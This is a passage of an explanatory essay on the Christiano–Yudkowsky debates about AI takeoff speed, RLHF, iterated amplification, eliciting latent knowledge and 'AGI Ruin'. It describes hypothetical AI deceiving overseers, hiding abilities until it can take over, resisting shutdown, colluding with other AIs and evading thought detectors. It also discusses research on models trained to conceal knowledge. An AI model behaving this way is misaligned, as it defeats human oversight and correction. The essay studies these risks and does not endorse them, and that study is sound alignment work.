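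Christiano added that his story limits how strong the example can be as evidence, whether or not the story is true. If you gave the story a one-in-three chance before thinking about chimpanzees, then a jump like ours had at least a one-in-three chance even if intelligence improves smoothly for anyone who aims at it. Inherent unevenness could make the jump at most three times as likely, so seeing the jump should at most triple your odds that intelligence is inherently uneven. Yudkowsky answered that stories invented to explain away inconvenient data usually deserve a low probability to begin with.

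Yudkowsky's main reply was about generality. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Since relatively few genes separate them from chimpanzee brains, he argued that some small change in design must bring competence in a huge range of subjects at once, even without selection for those subjects. He conceded that AI might follow a different curve because developers do aim at generality, and he thought GPT-3 had a broad but shallow kind of it. But he wanted Christiano to describe the curve and explain why it would include several years of economically useful AI just before AI became dangerous.

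Christiano argued that if generality is so useful, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found that plausible, but he didn't see why it would take years to get from there to something dangerous if the developers then gave the system 100 times the computing power. In the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, an AI reading group objected that Christiano's point about what evolution selects for doesn't seem to explain why there is also a large gap in ability between an ordinary person and Einstein.

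In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a very rough probability. He gave 50 percent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

For the first claim, Ngo considered why other animals have so little culture. The explanation most favourable to Christiano is that evolution doesn't select for it directly. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Ngo gave this a 45 percent chance of being the main explanation, although he noted that other kinds of cooperation have overcome the same obstacles, often by starting among relatives. He gave a 40 percent chance to the explanation that culture isn't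 much use to animals with weaker minds, and 15 percent to the explanation that it is too complex for them to evolve.

If culture is of little use to weaker minds, its value may rise abruptly as minds improve. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 percent, the average is 20, so a modest improvement in copying doubles how long knowledge survives. AI could have similar thresholds.

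Ngo doubted the second claim because researchers overlook things too. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the details of a network to training, and they may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They could train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, which would be much like evolution. If an overlooked idea works better with more computing power, finding it late will cause a bigger jump.

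He judged Christiano's argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. One reply, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argued that his second question missed the point. Christiano could be right even if people aren't better optimizers than evolution, because people select for usefulness and evolution didn't. The correction is fair, but it doesn't help if developers can't measure usefulness well. Human evolution shows that a large jump in ability is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether thousands of well-paid engineers looking for usefulness would make that jump in one step.

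### Could progress stay out of the figures?

Even if AI improved smoothly, Yudkowsky didn't expect the progress to show up in the doubling test. His first reason was regulation. In 2021 scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He thought the world could end before most people were allowed to buy a self-driving car. He said that if governments cared so much about doubling output, they would open their borders and let people build houses. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that it was improbable that every country would refuse to allow this.

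His second reason was that an AI could deceive people. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does has a motive to behave well and wait until it can hide everything. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Growth during that year would be lower than the AI's real ability would allow, so anyone watching the figures would be falsely reassured.

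Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to measure. When Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly stayed on an existing trend in predicting text, the writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could have told from that trend when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky agreed that such smooth curves don't show when the important abilities will appear. Christiano replied that he would happily forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should name a measure he did care about. Yudkowsky made few forecasts about the time before the end of the world, but he did say that 10 percent growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

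These objections are good reasons not to treat steady economic growth as proof of safety. They also make Yudkowsky's view hard to test, because it allows for ordinary growth right up to takeoff. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, so he was less certain of his own view than the argument might suggest. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put slow takeoff at 69 percent, slightly lower than before the debate.

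### Jumps in the historical record

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts studied how often technology jumps. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years, and a large one at least 100. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

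*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one moderate or large discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. In all, 63 separate events produced 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

Ten examples show that such jumps happen, but they aren't a fair estimate of how often, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. The size of a jump also depends on the curve they fitted to the earlier data, which were sometimes sparse. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate attempt to count without that selection bias. It found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, as the author supposed, the rate falls to 8 percent. AI Impacts'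 own figure was 32 percent of trends.

Some of the jumps also mattered less than their size suggests. Germany's First World War Paris Gun fired shells about six times higher than anything people had launched before, but had little military effect. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic greatly cut the record crossing time, because any aeroplane that could make the journey at all was much faster than a ship. Jumps like this are better evidence for Yudkowsky, who thinks general intelligence also has a threshold. But his view requires a jump at one particular stage of AI, in a field full of competitors, which should be less likely than a jump somewhere in a technology's history.

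Nate Soares of MIRI thought "discontinuity" was the wrong thing to look for. In comments that Bensinger posted in the LessWrong thread on rebuttals, Soares said he expected new systems to start on much steeper curves than old ones. He gave the example of Google's search engine, which improved very quickly between not working and working a little. He thought one such system might pass all human knowledge in an afternoon without any break in its own curve. Grace replied that she had meant exactly such cases, where one system does much better than the one before it.

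### Warning time and control

If Christiano is right, people will see the change coming. They can test AIs that are slightly below human level, learn from mistakes and persuade governments to act. If Yudkowsky is right, most experts may still think transformative AI is decades away when it arrives, and researchers will need to have solved alignment by then without realistic trials.

Alexander points out, however, that in a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first system decides what happens, provided that it obeys them. A careful team could then do everything right without having to lobby anyone. In a slow takeoff, governments and large companies compete as usual, and nobody can control the outcome. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have more reason to work on policy.

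A smooth takeoff could still leave one company in charge. A commenter in the same LessWrong thread noted that laboratories might release a new system only about every two months. If capabilities rise steeply enough around human level, a two-month lead could be decisive even without a discontinuity.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would make good use of a warning. Covid, for example, spread in fairly predictable waves, but rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. Raemon, whom Alexander quotes, thought a slow takeoff might be more frightening than a fast one. Raemon's reasons were that the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and that fairly stupid AI systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence existed.

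Christiano didn't think a slow takeoff made AI safe. He told Yudkowsky in the second set of chats that the danger from misaligned AI was almost independent of takeoff speed. A fast takeoff makes early preparation more valuable, but at any speed people would be creating new competitors with goals of their own. He thought only a deliberate effort could prevent that from going badly.

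## Can the AI methods we already have be aligned?

Christiano had begun working on alignment before he wrote about takeoff. In November 2016 he argued that researchers should concentrate on what he called "prosaic" AI, which could do what people do but would be built from known methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AI would probably be impossible to align, and that people first needed to understand intelligence much more deeply.

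### Why start with ordinary machine learning?

Christiano illustrated the danger with an automated company that its owners have trained to maximize profit. It might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also get better at lobbying and extortion. The owners would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward, but they would lose that control once it became more powerful than they were. Nobody knew how to train a system to pursue its owners' real wishes instead of an easily calculated number.

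Christiano claimed only that prosaic AI had a better than 10 percent chance of happening. He thought it was worth working on anyway, partly because researchers could start at once. They could already write code that might reach superhuman ability with enough computing power, and most of the missing details didn't affect the alignment proposals they had. Even if every design needed its own solution, researchers could work on the most likely one. If that design had a 50 percent chance of being used, knowing the right design in advance would at most double their speed.

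Timing was another reason. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. AI that arrived that early would probably be built with known methods. If prosaic AI has a 10 percent chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late, the prosaic case accounts for slightly more than half of the expected value of the work (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

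Christiano replied to researchers who thought the problem hopeless that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that their arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do so. He added that if they were right, it would be vital to know, because people would then have to agree not to build such systems.

Christiano pointed out that anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so he also set a demanding condition for success: an aligned system should be about as capable and as cheap as the best AI that somebody could build without worrying about alignment. Otherwise, whoever accepted the most risk would have the best AI, and only strict international enforcement could prevent a race. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) later split this condition into two: developers must be able to afford to train the aligned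 system, and it must perform well enough once trained.

Christiano also wanted methods that would keep working however powerful the AI became. MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine-learning systems similarly rules out any solution that depends on the AI never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy (Taylor, 2016).

The demand that alignment methods slow AI down only a little fits Christiano's picture of takeoff, in which many companies compete throughout. In 2018 he thought a method that made AI even ten times slower would be almost hopeless. Yudkowsky, who expected one project to pull ahead, was willing to consider methods that made it about 20 times slower.

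### Learning from human preferences

It is easy to write a formula that rewards a robot for moving forward, but hard to write one for a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge the behaviour instead. A person watches two clips of the program in action, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains to maximise the predicted reward, while people keep comparing new clips.

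The predictor gives each clip a total reward, *R*₁ or *R*₂, and turns the difference into a probability:

chance that the person prefers clip 1 = *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

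| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, much worse on others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated cheetah running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
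| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level much of the time, but confused when the background changed |

The first two kinds of task already had a scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the program and used to check the results. Their contractors spent between half an hour and five hours on each task, and judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. In ordinary Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

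When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of what they wanted. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. People had to keep giving feedback as the program found new ways to earn reward.

Developers use a version of this method on language models, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, with written answers in place of video clips. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). Other laboratories also adopted the method.

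The main limit of training an AI on human ratings is that it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warned that an AI trained to maximize users' ratings might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into rating it highly.

Recent evidence suggests that training has gone well where people can check the results. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but says the hard part of the problem is still to come. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog distinguishes failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception, from errors in work that people find hard to supervise, which flawed human judgment can miss. Developers also keep training away the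 misbehaviour they notice, so a model could come to look aligned whether or not it is, and better ratings can't show which is true if the raters are missing problems.

### Amplifying the judge

Christiano's proposal for this problem was iterated amplification, which gives the human judge more and more help from AI. It is meant for questions such as which of two public transport plans is better, where a person's quick opinion isn't good enough and the real results take ten years to appear. It works as follows:

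1. A person takes a question and thinks of a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current AI answers the smaller question. The person may put more questions to other copies, then combines the answers into a reply to the original question.
3. Developers collect many questions and replies, and train the AI to produce the final reply directly.
4. The improved AI replaces the old copies, and the person moves on to harder questions.

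Suppose there are eight numbered boxes, each containing a slip that names another box. The slips lead from box 1 to box 4, then to 2, 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 and back to 1. The AI can see all the slips but doesn't yet know what to do with them, and the person has time to open only two boxes.

In the first round, the person answers questions about two moves without help. From box 1, the slips lead to box 4 and then box 2, so the answer is 2. Developers train the AI on many questions like this, rearranging the slips each time so it can't memorize the answers.

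In the second round, the person is asked where four moves from box 1 lead. They ask one copy of the AI where two moves from box 1 lead, and it answers 2. They then ask another copy where two moves from box 2 lead, and it answers 5. The person correctly replies "5" without having opened a box. Developers then train the AI to answer four-move questions directly. Two copies of the new AI can answer eight-move questions, and after six rounds the AI can answer 64-move questions.

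If every question splits in two, an AI that has been through 20 rounds approximates the work of about a million people (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), provided nothing has gone wrong. It doesn't have to follow the steps those people would have taken, because it learns only from questions and final answers.

Unlike the box puzzle, which has one right answer, a transport plan involves values as well as facts. A person comparing two plans might ask about costs, risks and which groups each plan serves, and then decide how much each of these matters. Christiano hoped the AI would learn to make such judgments as it learned to do the work. The copies of the AI needn't collaborate efficiently, because if ten working together do even slightly better than one, the AI still has something better than itself to imitate.

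Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five puzzles, including a version of this one with 64 elements and another about finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned all five almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas the other AI needed tens of millions of correct answers.

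However, a simple hand-written program played the part of the person. The experiment shows that an AI can learn from its own combined answers without the process breaking down. The researchers acknowledged that it provides no evidence on whether people can split up real problems this way.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky had written up his doubts in March 2018, some months before those results appeared, and published them with Christiano's replies. He very much liked the idea that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as decent as the original, while an AI trained to win that person's approval might learn to manipulate them. But he didn't see how the rest of the plan could work.

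His first objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The whole system may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the messages mean. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, none of them seeing the whole task. Yudkowsky imagined that these workers could learn algebra in a day but not calculus. If they designed an AI using a technique based on calculus, no worker could tell whether the design was for good or evil, however kind they were.

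Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still run a harmful search without realizing it, and that his plan would fail if they did. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break mental work into smaller pieces, and suggested testing this on simple tasks.

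Yudkowsky also doubted that many limited minds would add up to a great one. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo, which improves by learning to imitate the results of its own search. Yudkowsky pointed out that Go has rules for who has won, but amplification has only the judgment of the people inside it, so it can't get wiser than they would be with unlimited time. Christiano accepted this, but expected that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers.

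Another objection was that an AI's output may contain more than its trainers asked for. Suppose you train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can easily check that the program works, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't write such a program, but an imitation that merely seems human might, because it could differ from a person in any way that people can't detect. The kind of error in the imitation matters. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that differed from him only in having an IQ five points lower.

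Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he had never planned to rely on it. He hoped that a somewhat smarter AI would oversee each new one and understand its thinking well enough to spot hidden side effects. Researchers would also search for situations in which the new AI might behave terribly, or try to prove that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

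Small flaws might also compound, because in each round the AI imitates a group that contains earlier imitations. If every round preserved 99 percent of the first person's trustworthiness, 20 rounds would preserve 82 percent and 100 rounds only 37 percent. Christiano expected the imitations to "mess up all over the place", but he distinguished mistakes from bad intentions. An AI that is less clever than the person it imitates makes the group less capable without turning it against anyone. And if each overseer can catch harmful optimization in the AI it trains, the danger needn't grow from round to round. This is a good answer only if the overseers are reliable.

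Yudkowsky thought the imitators themselves would be dangerous. Playing Go exactly as the nineteenth-century master Shusaku did is harder than beating him, and an AI that could faithfully imitate people would likewise have to be more capable than the people it imitated. Developers would then need a superintelligence before they had any way to align one. Christiano again agreed about exact imitation, but said that with good oversight he could use much cruder copies.

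Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour and removing the dishonest ones by checking them against real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million days of human thinking, perhaps for each dishonest predictor. Christiano expected that clever mathematics could greatly reduce that time, but he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons and now preferred methods for inspecting an AI's reasoning.

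Yudkowsky concluded that the whole plan would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use because few other ideas addressed any part of the problem directly. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real. He thought MIRI's more abstract research would eventually run into them too, and that doing that research first postponed them.

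Yudkowsky was right that a system built from aligned parts isn't automatically aligned, and Christiano never said it was. They disagreed about whether people could make the system more capable without introducing a hidden search for some other goal. The 2018 puzzles didn't test this, because cheating wouldn't help a program that follows slips of paper from box to box.

### The diamond in the vault

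Two years later Christiano identified a gap in his own proposal. An AI trained to predict what Alice will say may need to work out what she is thinking. Researchers can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a report of her thoughts, so training might produce a report that merely sounds plausible. He called knowledge that can't be checked in this way "inaccessible". Amplification gives people access to whatever they can reason out with help, but an AI may also learn useful things by trial and error that no chain of human questions would reach. He therefore doubted that amplification could be enough by itself. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic about alignment overall, and was trying to find the hardest cases.

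After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on alignment problems. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about events that people can't see.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and sensors. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show for every possible plan. A second model estimates how much people will like the predicted video, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest score. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The prediction model has to represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't predict that the camera would still show a diamond.

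An obvious solution is to add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions about what it knows. Developers could train it on easy cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the AI knows into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If you ask each of them whether the diamond is in the vault, you get these answers:

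| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber openly takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so the reporters get identical scores. If the people labelling the videos make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistake.

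Christiano and colleagues treated the research as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case where the method fails. They considered only the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave little time to fix it. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this danger in 2022.

One of the builder's moves was amplification, in which AI assistants could teach people enough science to understand the hidden trick and label harder cases correctly. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it. For example, people may be able to train an AI that predicts how a protein folds but not have the resources to train one that explains why. Assistants that could explain everything the guard AI knows might take much more to train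 than the guard AI itself. The method would then fail Christiano's condition that aligned AI must compete with unaligned AI.

The builder could instead ask people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, just as a list of atoms and their positions has no entry for furniture. In its announcement, ARC describes this core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

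The three researchers hoped by the end of 2022 either to have made significant progress towards a solution or to understand clearly why the problem was hard. The problem as they posed it remains unsolved, and the 2026 post on Anthropic's blog uses it as an example of work that is hard to supervise.

Experiments have shown that a model's output can differ from the information it holds internally. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose, who used simple probes on a language model's internal activity to recover correct answers even when its output was wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews similar findings, including a study by Burns and colleagues that found signs of truth and falsehood inside models without using labelled answers.

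Other researchers have tried to get models to reveal what they hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Many techniques helped an auditor guess the secret, and the best ones involved writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

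Two methods from 2026 train models to be honest. *Split Personality Training* adds a second persona that can draw on the model's internal states and report what the main persona leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* exposes the model to judges of varying quality, in the hope that it will later behave as if an ideal judge were watching.

These methods are useful for catching a model that hides something the researchers already know. Cywiński's team could confirm each success because they had planted the secret themselves. In the vault example, nobody knows the answer, and a probe that has worked on every case people can check might be tracking what people would believe instead of what is true.

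## Can alignment mistakes be corrected in time?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubted that this would be enough for AI, but they disagreed about how much researchers could learn before a failure became fatal. That June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), 43 numbered points on why he expected AI to kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) Christiano replied within the month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

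### The first attempt that counts

Yudkowsky called his list poorly organized, but most of it belongs to one argument. He set a low bar for success. He would have accepted an AI that could do the one large job he thought necessary with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thought alignment might have simple solutions, like one that researchers found for neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid. Researchers then discovered that max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero, worked much better. Yudkowsky thought people could find such solutions for alignment if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked.

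Yudkowsky didn't expect developers to get another try if they failed to align a dangerous AI, meaning one that could kill everyone if its goals were bad. Such an AI might, for example, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble molecular machinery, or hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker AIs, but a bad enough mistake with a dangerous one would leave nobody alive to correct it, so Yudkowsky wrote of a "first critical try". He also thought developers couldn't keep to weaker AIs indefinitely, because he expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could, and a very weak AI, though safe, wouldn't stop them.

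Yudkowsky also argued that training works by scoring what an AI does, and nobody can score an AI on whether it kills its operators. Developers therefore have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour carries over when it is more capable.

Developers might not catch alignment mistakes in time, because an AI might behave well on purpose to fool them. If this problem is a typical one, with half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appearing before it and half after, the later half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding them. Researchers could try to produce those problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to guess which ones were coming. An AI also can't really face the choice of overthrowing its makers until it is able to. Researchers can stage that choice for a weak model and train it to refuse, but Yudkowsky expected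 this to produce local patches that would fail in a much more capable mind.

Yudkowsky also argued that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they cause bad predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in training. He concluded that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. His evidence was again that evolution produced people who use contraception. He added that developers had no general way to give a system a chosen goal or to check that it had that goal. If they trained a system against a detector for bad thoughts, it would have fewer bad thoughts, but some would be harder to detect.

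Developers might instead aim for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thought this would conflict with almost any other goal, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky compared the task to teaching a system arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

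The first step of this argument is true almost by definition, since nobody can try again after an error that kills everyone. The later steps are claims about how training works, and in 2022 neither side had much direct evidence for them.

### How much Christiano granted

Christiano thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected that once AI had a large effect on the world, the world would become unrecognizable within years, possibly months. He agreed with Yudkowsky that training an AI to earn reward doesn't generally make it want reward, and that a capable enough AI could do well in training regardless of its goals, because doing well would preserve its influence. By his count, ARC's report on the diamond in the vault described at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the 20 or so technical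 ones in Yudkowsky's list, and only about half overlapped.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people might not learn from failure in the usual way. He thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, but Covid lowered his estimate.

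Christiano thought Yudkowsky kept confusing two claims. He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that people can't learn about it beforehand from experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models that go wrong in instructive ways, and they can measure how well they understand a network's inner workings. He thought the lack of outside pressure to solve alignment made it a vastly harder problem for institutions, but not such a harder scientific problem.

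The complaint isn't quite fair, because Yudkowsky had written that developers could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. He doubted that the information would be about the right problems.

### Small steps and hidden motives

Christiano saw no reason why developers would train an AI at one level of capability and then jump to a much higher one. They can keep training it as it becomes more capable, so each time its good behaviour only has to carry over to a slightly more capable system. He expected early systems to do impressive engineering in a similar way, by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large projects.

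This is a good answer to the claim that everything depends on one enormous leap. But there is still a first critical try, because one of the steps, however small, takes AI from being unable to defeat people to being able to.

Christiano pointed out that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, and any other problems they missed make no difference. Solving it lets them go on to study the problems that appear later. This reasoning is sound as long as developers can tell whether they have succeeded. But a model that has stopped deceiving them might get the same scores as one that has become better at deceiving them, much as the two reporters in the vault example did.

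Christiano also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to take over. He argued that developers train AI to do impressive things, so training will select against any system that holds back. But this argument doesn't rule out hidden motives, since by his own account an AI with bad motives could do its best work throughout training.

Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy for training than natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans then ran the breeding programme carefully, it might fail only at a level far beyond present human ability. Breeding is a better analogy, but breeders have never worked with animals that understood what the breeders wanted.

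Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was weak evidence. He wrote that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

### Could AI help to align AI?

Christiano expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thought AI would start doing this in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research, and that by the time it reached that point it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He therefore rejected the picture of recursive self-improvement in which AI becomes lethal before it is useful for alignment.

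Speeding up alignment research and AI development equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the present pace people need ten more years to solve alignment and five to build dangerous AI. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and dangerous AI takes two and a half. For the order to change, AI would have to speed up alignment more than AI development, or developers would have to use it mostly for alignment. Christiano acknowledged that AI assistance doesn't make the problem go away.

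Yudkowsky mainly objected that people couldn't check the work. He argued that if you can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be weaker than you in that field. Christiano replied that checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He is plainly right about mathematical proofs and programs that must pass a test. A method for aligning superintelligence is harder to check, because nobody can safely run the most important test.

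Yudkowsky also thought having AIs check each other would be useless. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips might approve a dangerous design from one that wanted staples, if each could verify the other's promise to share the universe. Christiano thought early AIs would be too messy to understand each other by reading code. He also argued that developers wouldn't have to rely on the AIs' incentives, because they could keep training until they found an AI that raised strong objections to the others' proposals. And he thought an AI that had practised mainly on research might become superhuman at research before it became superhuman at manipulating people.

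He did later retract his claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) raised the related concern that plans like Christiano's depend on AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people, and that developers may find it hard to stop at that level.

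### One decisive act

A project that has aligned its own AI still has to worry about the projects behind it. Yudkowsky concluded that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", one action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was to burn all GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He argued that because people can't do such a task today, any AI that could do it would be too powerful to be harmless. He therefore dismissed alignment methods that work only on weak systems.

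Christiano called the idea misguided. He argued that aligned AI could lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the danger convincingly. It could also use up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For instance, a rogue AI can't grow by hacking if other AIs have already found and closed the security holes.

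Christiano also objected on political grounds. A company powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments by ordinary means to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success, but Christiano gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity.

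In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one reader complained that people had for years avoided an obvious question: if several groups will have powerful AI and at least one would destroy the world with it, what will stop that one? Another replied that many researchers expected no project to get far ahead and expected smaller disasters to come first. In their view, keeping aligned projects in the lead and catching failures early would take the place of a single decisive act. This plan is reasonable for the early years, but it has to keep working against careless latecomers, which is partly why Christiano cared so much about keeping aligned AI as cheap and capable as any other kind.

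According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, amid public alarm over the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared human extinction. Ordinary politics began to look less hopeless, but the call didn't bind anyone, and Yudkowsky's argument was about whether everyone would actually stop.

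### How much depends on takeoff?

Each man's view of alignment fits his view of takeoff. A sudden rise in ability could break many safeguards at once and leave one project far enough ahead to perform a pivotal act. A gradual rise lets developers practise on slightly weaker systems and use them as assistants, and it probably leaves no project with such a lead.

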